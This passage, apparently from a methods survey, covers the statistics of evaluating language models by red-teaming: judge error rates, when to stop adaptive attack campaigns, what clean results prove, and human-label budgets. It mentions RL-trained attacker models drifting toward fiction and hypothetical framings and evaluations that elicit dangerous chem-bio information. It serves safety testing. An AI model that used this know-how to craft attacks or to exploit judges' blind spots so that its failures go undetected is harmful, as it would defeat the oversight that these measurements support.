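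Yields also rise when the attacker learns. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each success. Across three training runs, its median success rate against the target was 4% over the first three updates and 40% over the last three. A tester using a one-step rule might have stopped before the success rate rose. ARES also adapts. It chooses topics, personas and tactics evenly for the first 500 rounds, then gives more weight to those that have worked, so its yield in the first 500 rounds is a poor guide to its later yield.

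### The judged rate cannot fall below α

The break-even calculation so far has counted only findings that people confirmed. Stopping when the judge's flags become rare would take less work, but they may never become rare, because the expected share of attempts flagged can't fall below the judge's false positive rate, α. With α = 0.10, the judge would flag about 10% of attempts even if the target were perfectly safe, so a rule that stops when fewer than 5% are flagged should never stop, except by chance.

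Applying the economic rule to flags makes this worse. If a team values every flag at $100, an attempt on a target that never fails appears to be worth $10 and costs 10 cents, so the team would keep searching until its money ran out. It would stop earlier only if α were below 0.1%.

Subtracting α from the judged rate works in principle but takes a lot of data. At the break-even base rate of 0.74%, the judge flags 10.55% of attempts, compared with 10% on a target that never fails. Distinguishing these rates with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 23,000 attempts, more than the whole ARES search, even if the team knows α exactly. Counting confirmed findings avoids this problem because their rate, π(1 − β), falls to zero as π does.

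Merging similar findings can also help. If the judge keeps misreading the same stock reply, the team can count that reply once, and the rate of apparently new findings can drop below α. This doesn't work if the false positives all look different.

The second ARES search had a discovery rate of 4.3%, below the rough 6% that the human check suggested for α. Either the estimate was too high, or the judge made fewer false positives on the retrained target, perhaps because plain refusals are easier to judge. Because α sets a lower limit on the discovery rate, it cannot have been above 4.3% in that search. If it was 3% and the judge missed nothing, about 1.3% of attempts succeeded, and fewer than a third of the findings were genuine. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as often nuanced cases where the line between help and harm is subjective, and judges are likely to make mistakes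 on such cases. The retraining clearly removed most of the failures the judge could detect. Settling whether the true rate afterwards was 4% or close to zero would require human labels from the second search.

### A search that only looks exhausted

Missed successes cause the opposite mistake, stopping too early. A search may have used up the failures its judge recognises while the target still fails in 5% of attempts, in a way the judge misses nine times out of ten. With α = 0.10 as before, each attempt produces a confirmed finding 0.5% of the time, so it is worth 50 cents on average. It costs 60 cents (10 to make the attempt and 50 for reviews), so the rule ends the search. With a perfect judge, the same attempt would be worth $5 and cost 35 cents.

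The judge's flags don't reveal this kind of failure either, because J = 1 − 0.10 − 0.90 = 0. The judge flags 10% of attempts whether or not the target fails.

The HarmBench classifier had a blind spot like this and missed most of the misinformation from Llama 3. A search for misinformation with that judge could easily seem to have run out of successes to find. Testers can check for this by reading some of the responses that the judge passed. In the example, 5% of those responses are real successes, so reading 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

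New findings can also become rare because the attacker keeps producing similar attacks. Tava converted the attacker's prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance between prompts for the same request. By the end of training, the average distance had fallen by 36% to 40%, and 13% to 21% of prompt pairs were near-duplicates, compared with under 5% at the start. Attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in early training to 63% in late training. A team that counted only new kinds of failure would have seen fewer over time, while the target's weaknesses to other kinds of attack went largely untested.

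The HarmBench classifier supplied the rewards in this experiment. Tava acknowledges that the classifier's preferences may have contributed to the shift, but nobody checked this by labelling the responses by hand.

### Rates measured at the moment of stopping

Suppose the target never fails, α is 10%, and a team stops testing after the first block of 100 attempts with fewer than five flags. Each block has only a 2.4% chance of having so few, but the team keeps testing until one does, which takes about 4,200 attempts on average. The last block then has an average flag rate of 3.6%. The team may report that the discovery rate fell from 10% to under 4%, although neither the target nor the judge changed.

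Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for this kind of bias. For a rate calculated over all attempts up to the stop,

average observed rate − true rate = −Cov(observed rate, number of attempts) / average number of attempts

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If high rates end a campaign early, long campaigns have low rates, so the covariance is negative and the observed rate is too high on average. If low rates end it early, the covariance is positive and the observed rate is too low on average. If the campaign's length is fixed in advance, the covariance is zero and stopping adds no bias.

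A search that stops at a quota of successes ends early when successes come quickly, so it overstates the success rate, especially when the quota is small. With a true rate of 5% and a perfect judge, a formula in the same paper gives an average observed rate of 15.8% for stopping at the first success. Stopping at the fifth gives about 6.1%. With a quota of 4,000 the bias is negligible, so the stopping rule did not distort the 63.5% that ARES reported, though judge errors could have.

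Tava's study shows how the problem arises in practice. The plan was to check each of the three training runs every four rounds. A run would show reduced diversity if its attacks kept less than 75% of their original spread, with the whole 95% confidence interval below 75% and the attacker still effective:

| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 108% | 84% | 79% | 0 |
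| Round 8 | 67% | 77% | 79% | 0 |
| Round 12 | 63% | 61% | 63% | 3 |

(Run 1 failed at round 8 because its interval reached 75.4%.) Training ended after round 12, partly because of budget, but the decision came just after a routine measurement had put all three intervals below 75%. The intervals are therefore *nominal*, meaning that they would have 95% coverage if the stopping point had been fixed beforehand, and Tava warns that they may be optimistic.

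Diversity fluctuated during training. In Run 1, it fell to 66% after the sixteenth update and was back at 83% two updates later. Stopping at a low point therefore exaggerates the loss. But diversity usually changed by only four to six percentage points between measurements, so the stopping rule cannot plausibly explain the total loss of 37 to 39 points. The claim that diversity fell below 75% is less certain, because the upper ends of the final intervals were only five to seven points below that threshold. All three intervals extended above 75% in an additional analysis that adjusted for the attacks having become longer.

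After deciding to stop, Tava drew new attacks for the final check, and the results were within three points of the previous ones. Drawing new samples removes the effect of chance in the earlier draw, but these came from the same attackers, which were chosen when their diversity was low. Between 47% and 74% of the new samples' texts also appeared in the earlier samples. Fixing the number of rounds in advance, or training more attackers for 12 rounds, would test whether the decline is typical.

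Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, avoid this bias by running every adaptive search for a fixed 1,000 or 3,200 rounds. Their judge's verdicts still decide which risks to test next, so the researchers warn that the failure rates do not estimate how often failures occur in real use. A fixed length can also waste money on an exhausted search or cut off a productive one. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound that stays valid whenever testers stop, so testers can respond to the results without biasing the conclusion.

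## Stopping with nothing found: what a clean result shows

A team that follows an economic stopping rule, as in the ARES example, stops because further attempts are likely to cost more than they yield. A developer whose campaign has found nothing usually wants to draw a stronger conclusion, that attacks on the target rarely or never succeed. A run of failures can support that conclusion, but the run must be longer if the judge misses successes, and it shows little unless people have read whatever the judge flagged.

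### Counting clean attempts

Suppose each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If a team with a perfect judge makes 299 attempts and none succeeds, it can therefore rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

With an imperfect judge, an attempt produces a recognised success with probability π(1 − β) instead of π, so the team needs

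n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − π(1 − β))

| Success rate to rule out | Perfect judge | 85% recall | 20% recall | False alarms at 85% recall, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 351 | 1,497 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,523 | 14,978 | 352 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 35,243 | 149,786 | 3,524 |

A good approximation is 3 divided by π(1 − β), so halving the recall doubles the number of attempts.

The last column gives the number of flags to expect from a target that never fails. With 35 false alarms in 351 attempts, "nothing found" can only mean that people read the alarms and confirmed none. A team that insisted on no flags would almost never pass a safe target. α would have to be below about 1 in 6,800 for a safe target to have a 95% chance of getting through 351 attempts without a flag.

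If reviewers check only a random half of the alarms, the effective recall falls from 85% to 42.5%, and the team needs 704 attempts instead of 351 to rule out a 1% success rate. Recall may also be lower on the target being tested than it was where it was measured. The HarmBench classifier found only 10 of 26 successes on Llama 3, and with that recall the team would need 778 attempts. No number of attempts can rule out a kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

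Small clean samples show very little. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, checked 20 components for false alarms and found none. It reports the false-alarm rate as at most 13.9% rather than zero. For a red team with 85% recall, 20 clean attempts would give an upper limit of about 16%.

These numbers are also minimums. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection in vehicles, derives the same formula and notes that any failure raises the number of tests required. With one confirmed successful attack and a perfect judge, ruling out a 1% success rate takes 473 attempts, provided the team chose that number in advance.

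### How much a clean benchmark should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two hypotheses: the target produces harmful responses at an elevated rate, p_u, or at a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. After n independent prompts with no harmful response, one should multiply the odds of the elevated rate by

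Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a common benchmark of 520 harmful requests. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result makes Λ₀ about 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate fall nearly fourteenfold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the result is hardly any evidence against the higher rate. Without comparing two rates, 520 clean prompts give a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about 1 in 174.

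Both hypotheses allow some harmful responses, so Λ₀ measures evidence of improvement, not of complete safety. By Kaur's figures, even a benchmark result of one harmful response in 520 favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven.

The judge enters this analysis only through a definition. Kaur takes the harm rate to be whatever rate the scoring rule produces, so the mathematics holds for any judge but describes judged harm. To apply it to genuine harm, assume that people review every flag, and multiply both rates by the judge's recall:

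| Judge's recall | Upper limit after 520 clean prompts | Evidence for 0.5% over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57% | 13.7 to 1 |
| 85% | 0.68% | 9.2 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 1.7 to 1 |

Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline responses, raises the judged rate and can make a benchmark informative about a category that was previously too rare. This works if the borderline responses are worth counting. If the extra flags are false positives, clean results stop occurring. With α = 0.10, a safe target would collect about 52 flags on AdvBench.

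#### The limit for rare harms

The number of clean prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Doubling the odds in favour of a halved rate takes 138 prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, and about 139,000 when it is 0.001%. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and a clean benchmark of that size cannot double the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that developers who suspect a harm is this rare rely on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular harm is.

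The chosen ceiling of 100,000 is low for automated testing. Perez and colleagues put half a million questions to their chatbot in 2022. Ten times as many prompts would lower the limiting rate tenfold, but only if the extra prompts were independent, which is difficult to achieve. Benchmarks contain many variations on a few templates, and responses to similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide as much evidence as about 274 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but it suggests that generating more paraphrases adds little evidence.

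### Counting an adaptive campaign as one trial

Attempts that depend on earlier ones are not independent trials, so Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

For example, suppose half of all runs get stuck on an approach that never works, while the other half succeed on 2% of attempts. A single run of 299 attempts then has about a 50% chance of finding nothing, because it may be one of the stuck runs. Using the average success rate of 1% for every attempt would put that chance at only about 5%. The chance that five separate runs of 299 attempts all find nothing is about 3%.

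Kaur's formula still works if the two harm rates are replaced by the probabilities that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe target (q₁) and against an acceptably safe one (q₀). If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign lowers the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. If q₀ is instead 0.85, the attacker succeeds almost as often against acceptably safe targets as against unsafe ones, so a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

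Judge error reduces this advantage too. If a successful campaign contains one genuine success, the judge has 20% recall, and people reject all false alarms, then q₁ drops from 0.9 to 0.18 and q₀ from 0.1 to 0.02, and the factor of nine shrinks to 1.2.

To estimate q₁, Kaur recommends testing a *positive control*, a model known to have the weakness. Using the same judge as in the real campaign measures the attacker and the judge together. If the campaign regularly misses the known weakness, whether because of the attacker or the judge, then finding nothing in another model can't show that the model lacks it. The estimate will be too high, however, if the real target's failures are harder for the judge to detect than the control's.

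### A gate that failed nothing

The assumed recall of 20% is close to what Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found in a commercial system in *Catching One in Five*. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check decided whether simulated conversations of five to nine turns passed, and people then read the transcripts.

In one batch, the automated system caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). Over several batches, it caught roughly 18%. In another batch, it failed none of the 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 separate defects. If recall had been 20% and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 23 would have been about 0.6%, so recall was probably lower in that batch.

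The language-model judge had noticed many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The final pass or fail did not use those scores at all. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. (This makes it hard to see how that check could have caught the two recurring problems credited to it. They may have come from a separate log of low scores, in which case the 22% and the 0% measure different things.)

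The fault was mainly in how the company had connected the parts, and a better judge alone would not have fixed it. The cause doesn't matter when deciding whether to stop testing, because that decision depends on the final verdict. Testers should therefore measure recall on that verdict, after any thresholds, categories and software between the judge and the report.

#### Why zero cannot be corrected

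The usual correction for judge errors estimates the true rate as π = (observed − α)/J, where α is the judge's false positive rate. When the observed rate is zero, this gives −α/J, which is zero for a judge without false positives and negative for any other useful judge. The result is the same even if people have found 23 defects in the same conversations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judged rate of zero cannot even put a limit on the true rate without independent human data.

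That is right for their system but slightly too strong in general. If testers know that recall is at least 20%, then 100 conversations without a flag put an upper limit of about 15% on the defect rate. They can't calculate a limit for the batch with 23 defects, because the judge's recall there may have been zero. Either way, they need people to label some real failures, because they can't measure recall from a list of passes.

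People miss failures too. When two annotators independently read 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

### Moving the pass threshold

A team may only need to show that the success rate is below a limit such as 5%, and may prefer not to review every alarm. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the limit instead. If the team will accept a true rate of at most L, the corresponding judged rate is α + LJ. For the judge in the running example (α = 0.10, β = 0.15), a 5% limit becomes 13.75%. A target that the judge flags on 12% of attempts may therefore still meet the 5% limit.

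To pass, the judged rate has to be far enough below 13.75% that luck is an unlikely explanation. The margin covers chance in the judged attempts and in the human labels used to estimate α and β. For a 5% risk of passing a target that exactly meets the limit, the pass threshold is

t − 1.645 × √[t(1 − t)/n + L²β(1 − β)/n₁ + (1 − L)²α(1 − α)/n₀]

where t is the adjusted limit, n is the number of judged attempts, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of genuine successes and failures with human labels. With 2,000 judged attempts and 100 labelled successes:

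| Labelled failures (n₀) | Pass threshold | Chance that a perfectly safe target passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.2% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 12.1% | 99% |
| α and β known exactly | 12.5% | >99.9% |

With 200 labelled failures, uncertainty about α takes up most of the margin, and a target that never fails has only slightly more than a 50% chance of passing.

Using the human labels alone might work better. If 59 randomly chosen attempts contain no genuine success, they rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely to pass a good target than a test of the human labels alone. For a target with a true rate of 2.5%, the judge in the running example would need J² to exceed 3.9, but J cannot exceed 1. If recall stayed at 85%, the judge would help only if α fell to about 0.5%. At higher limits, such as the 25%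 in one of their simulations, ordinary judges can be worthwhile.

Their guarantee requires conditions that are hard to meet in red teaming. The labelled and judged attempts must be independent random samples from the same source, but a random 300 attempts on a target with a 1% success rate would contain only about three genuine successes, too few to estimate recall. Another target could supply plenty of successes, but the judge's recall may differ on those. The team must also choose its judge using other data, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration labels makes its error rates look too low. The guarantee is also approximate, because the risk of a false pass is 5% plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. The researchers warn that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and very small calibration sets.

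A shift in α can make the test ineffective. If the judge's false-positive rate on the new target is 7% instead of 10%, a target with a genuine rate of 5% will have a judged rate of about 10.9%. It will usually pass at the 12.1% threshold, even though its genuine rate is at the limit the test is supposed to enforce.

### Checking the results as they arrive

All of these tests assume that the team fixes the number of attempts beforehand. A team that plans 299 attempts and finds one success might carry on to 473, where one success is allowed. If the true rate is 1%, the team has a 5% chance of passing at 299, and extending to 473 adds 2.6 percentage points. If the team can also extend to 628, 773 and 913 attempts, with up to two, three and four successes allowed, the total chance of passing reaches about 12%. With no limit on extensions, a target with a 1% success rate would eventually pass.

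Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the number of observations is chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every observation, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. Testers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason without losing this guarantee.

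One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for every possible success rate. Each starts with $1 and bets on the outcome of every attempt, at odds that would be fair if that gambler's rate were the true one. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Once a gambler reaches $20, the team can reject that gambler's rate, and the interval at any moment contains the rates not yet rejected.

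#### A sequential test

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a test for a single limit based on the same principle. The tester chooses a rate to exclude, q, and a lower reference rate, p₀. Each failed attack adds ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − q)) to a running score, and each success subtracts ln(q/p₀). The target passes when the score reaches ln(20), for a 5% risk of error.

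With q = 1% and p₀ = 0.1%, a failed attack adds 0.009 and a success subtracts 2.3. A target passes after 332 attempts with no successes, or 587 with one, compared with 299 and 473 under the fixed plans. Being free to stop at any time therefore requires only 33 extra attempts in a clean campaign, but more if successes turn up. Given unlimited attempts, a target with a steady success rate below about 0.4% will eventually pass, but one with a rate between 0.4% and 1% may never pass.

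The test does not require independent attempts. It limits the risk of a false pass as long as every attempt has at least a probability q of success, given everything that has happened so far. An adaptive attacker can therefore use it, but a pass still applies only to that run. In the earlier example, a stuck run has no chance of success, so the test will correctly pass it. A pass also does not cover a target whose behaviour changes after testing ends, which is Singh's main subject.

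Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives a formula that needs no reference rate. For a 95% confidence level, the upper limit after n observations is

observed rate + √[ln(2 log₂(2n)/0.05)/(2n)]

Testing stops when the limit shows that the violation rate is acceptable or a matching lower limit shows that it is not. If the budget runs out first, the result is "undecided". The formula is far too cautious for rare failures. It would take about 32,300 clean attempts to rule out 1%, because the margin is the same as for a rate near one half. (For rates that really are near one half, the formula as printed grows too slowly with n to hold for ever.)

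#### Valid for the judged rate

Singh assumes that the scorer is trustworthy, and Mohandas takes the labels as given. If testers use a judge's verdicts instead, the guarantees still hold, but only for the rate of failures the judge reports. If the judge never raises a false alarm but catches only 20% of genuine failures, a test that correctly rules out a reported rate of 1% or higher rules out only genuine rates of 5% or higher.

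False positives cause the opposite problem. For the judge in the running example, a sequential test between judged rates of 10.75% (1% genuine) and 10% (perfectly safe) would take about 10,000 attempts on average to pass the safe target. Reviewing the 35 or so false alarms in 351 attempts would be much less work. The longer test also depends on α being exactly 10%. If α were 9.25% on this target, a genuine success rate of 1% would produce a judged rate of 10.0%, the same as for a perfectly safe target under the assumed error rates.

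Some sequential methods do allow for judge error. Li and colleagues, whose upper bound covers the chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure, warn that replacing true labels with a judge's verdicts can invalidate the bound, because missed failures make the remaining risk look smaller. They test two repairs. The first applies the judge to every session and has people audit a random share, much like the weighted reviews that Ao and colleagues use to correct a bandit's rewards. The second keeps the judge's verdict when the judge seems confident and asks for a true label otherwise. To bring the limit below 10%, their experiment needed, on average:

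| Method | Sessions tested | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| True label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Judge with random audits | 8,943 | 896 |
| Judge when confident, true label otherwise | 6,291 | 3,297 |

Random audits saved 2,149 labels but took 5,898 more sessions, so they save money if a label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as running and judging a session. The second repair was worse than labelling everything. Both repairs require every genuine failure, including those the judge passes, to have some chance of being audited.

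The "true" labels in this experiment came from language models. GPT-5.6 Sol examined only the sessions selected as possible failures based on an earlier model's scores. The results show how many labels each method needs when the labels are right, but the experiment did not test how people would perform as labelers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a very large clean sample may be weak evidence that a heavily used product won't fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably find nothing, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred failures.

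*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that each fail to elicit the behaviour on a single try may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, but an ordinary count records zero for both.

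They forecast how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. First they convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extending the line gives the forecast. For instance, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0045%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.091%. On the line through these points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.7:

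| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high.

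Most of these experiments did not use a judge. The researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword within it, from the model's output probabilities. This calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled complete responses and checked for the keyword, which can also appear in a harmless answer. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

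Scoring sampled responses with an ordinary judge would bring back the floor at α that affects the Best-of-N forecasts. With α = 0.01, elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion would both look like about 1%. The forecast depends entirely on the highest scores, and some of those would belong to prompts whose harmless responses the judge wrongly flags. People would need to check the flagged responses to the top-scoring prompts before fitting the line.

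The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts, and that attackers do not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that forecasts can be far too low if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set, because the line then describes only the more common kinds. To correct this, they fine-tune the model until its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

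*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into more common stages. A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, and a tester can estimate each stage from a modest sample. The stages are defined by a score that measures how close the model is to failing. If a judge supplies that score, the judge's errors can affect every stage.

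## How many human labels make an estimate reliable

Most campaigns find some successes, and the developer then wants to know how common they are. In the running example, attacks succeed on 5% of attempts, but the judge, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, reports 13.75%. The team sees only the reported rate. It wants to estimate the true rate with a standard error of one percentage point, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. A human label costs $5, as in the stopping calculations. Judge verdicts cost almost nothing, so we assume for now that the team can get as many as it wants.

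The simplest plan ignores the judge. People label m attempts chosen at random and count the successes, which gives an estimate with variance π(1 − π)/m. Setting this equal to 0.01² gives

m = 0.05 × 0.95/0.0001 = 475

A method that uses the judge is worth the trouble only if it needs fewer than 475 labels. Two well-known methods need more.

### Inverting the observed rate

Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction for judge errors, (observed rate − α)/J, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for automated judges. The team estimates α and β from a *calibration set* of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as in the campaign. The success rates may differ, so the set doesn't have to come from the campaign.

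An error of one point in the estimate of α moves the result by (1 − π)/J, or 1.27 points. An error of one point in β moves it by only π/J, or 0.07 points. If the calibration set contains m₀ failures and m₁ successes, and verdicts are unlimited, the variance is approximately

[(1 − π)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + π²β(1 − β)/m₁]/J²

A random calibration set of m responses with the same success rate has about 0.95m failures and 0.05m successes, and the formula becomes

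[(1 − π)α(1 − α) + πβ(1 − β)]/(J²m) = 0.1633/m

The team therefore needs about 1,633 labels, more than three times as many as it would need without a judge. It uses nearly all of them to measure α, which it must know to within about 0.8 points. Choosing the best mix of failures and successes for the calibration set would save two labels.

The method also needs enough verdicts. Even if the team knew α and β exactly, it would need p(1 − p)/(J² × 0.0001) verdicts, where p is the observed rate. That is about 2,108, so the original campaign of 2,000 attempts could not reach the target, however many labels the team collected.

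### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need α and β separately. In its plain form it works like the random audits that Ao and colleagues use to correct a bandit's rewards, with the same chance of review for every attempt:

estimated π = average verdict − average of (verdict − label) on the labelled sample

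In the example, this is 13.75% − 8.75% = 5%. The verdict minus the label is +1 for a false positive (9.5% of attempts), −1 for a missed success (0.75%) and 0 otherwise. The variance of this difference is 0.1025 − 0.0875², or 0.0948, so the team needs 948 labels.

That is still twice as many labels as the plan without a judge needs. The judge is wrong on 10.25% of attempts, while attacks succeed on only 5%, so the judge's errors vary more from sample to sample than the successes do. Measuring those errors accurately therefore takes more labels than measuring the success rate directly.

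A tuned version avoids this by giving the verdicts a weight, λ, as Ji, Pan and colleagues did for a bandit's rewards:

estimated π = average label + λ × (average verdict on all attempts − average verdict on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. If the labelled sample happens to contain more flags than the campaign as a whole, it probably contains more successes too, and the formula lowers the estimate. With unlimited verdicts, the best weight is π(1 − π)J/[p(1 − p)], which is 0.30 here. The variance is then

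π(1 − π)(1 − ρ²)/m, where ρ² = J²π(1 − π)/[p(1 − p)]

ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the example ρ² is 0.225, so the team needs 475 × 0.775, or 368 labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a planning rule. If a study would need m* human labels without a judge, then with N verdicts it needs

m = m*(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²m*/N)

With the campaign's 2,000 verdicts, that comes to 389 labels. More verdicts can bring it down to 368 but no lower.

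### Labelling flagged and passed responses at different rates

The methods so far choose responses to label without looking at the verdicts. In *two-phase sampling*, the judge scores every attempt, and people then label one random sample of the flagged responses and another of the passed ones. The team weights each sample by the size of its group:

estimated π = share flagged × success rate in the flagged sample + share passed × success rate in the passed sample

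On average this gives 0.1375 × 30.9% + 0.8625 × 0.87%, which is 4.25% + 0.75%, or 5%.

To find the best split, let W be a group's share of all attempts and S the standard deviation of the labels within it, which is √[r(1 − r)] for a success rate r. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²S²/m over the two groups, where m is now the number of labels in each. It is smallest when the labels are in proportion to WS, a rule called *Neyman allocation* after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. WS is 0.1375 × 0.462 = 0.0635 for the flagged responses and 0.8625 × 0.0928 = 0.0801 for the passed ones. The total is then

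m = (0.0635 + 0.0801)²/0.0001 = 206

with 91 labels for flagged responses and 115 for passed ones.

| Method | Human labels | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration set | 1,633 | $8,165 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 948 | $4,740 |
| Random labels, judge ignored | 475 | $2,375 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 368 | $1,840 |
| Two-phase sampling, best split | 206 | $1,030 |

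If people labelled the same fraction of flagged and passed responses, two-phase sampling would need 368 labels, the same number as tuned prediction-powered inference, because both methods use the same information when the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The further reduction comes from labelling a larger fraction of the flagged responses, since it is much less certain whether a flag is correct than whether a pass is.

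The team doesn't have to find the exact best split. Labelling equal numbers from each group takes 209 labels. But the requirement rises to 686 if nine tenths of the labels go to flagged responses, which a team might choose because the successes are there.

Labelling only flagged responses cannot show how many genuine cases the judge missed. About 40 labels are enough to estimate the share of attempts that are both flagged and genuine with a standard error of one point. At 85% recall, that share is 4.25%, close to the true rate of 5%. If recall were 20%, the share would be 1%, and the labels would miss the other four points. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, which showed that an analysis has to account for how a first test determined which patients got the definitive one.

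#### One missed success in 115 labels

The 206-label plan can understate the uncertainty of its estimate because the 115 passed responses contain, on average, only one genuine success. Each one found adds 0.75 percentage points to the estimate, and about 37% of such audits would find none. In that case, the usual formula would treat the passed group as having no variance and give a standard error of about 0.67 points, although misses could still make up as much as 2.2% of all attempts (the 95% upper limit when none are found in 115). For a published interval, it would be better to calculate limits for the two groups separately and combine them, or to label more passed responses.

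The team also needs rough estimates of the two success rates before it can choose a split. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gets them from a pilot of ten labels per group. If the pilot found no successes among passed responses, the estimated variance for that group would be zero, and it would receive no further labels. To prevent this, the method adds half a success and half a failure to each group's count, so zero successes in ten labels becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

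In the running example, a typical pilot would find three successes among ten flagged responses and none among ten passed ones. The rule would then send about 74% of the remaining labels to passed responses, more than the ideal 56%. The team would need 241 labels plus the 20 in the pilot, if it left the pilot out of the final estimate. That is still 107 fewer than tuned prediction-powered inference requires.

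### Why a weak judge can be worse than none

Suppose the judge's false-positive rate stays at 10% while its recall falls:

| Recall | J | Rogan–Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered | Two-phase, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.75 | 1,633 | 948 | 368 | 206 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 3,900 | 1,094 | 423 | 339 |
| 35% | 0.25 | 15,500 | 1,236 | 461 | 430 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 93,500 | 1,320 | 473 | 465 |

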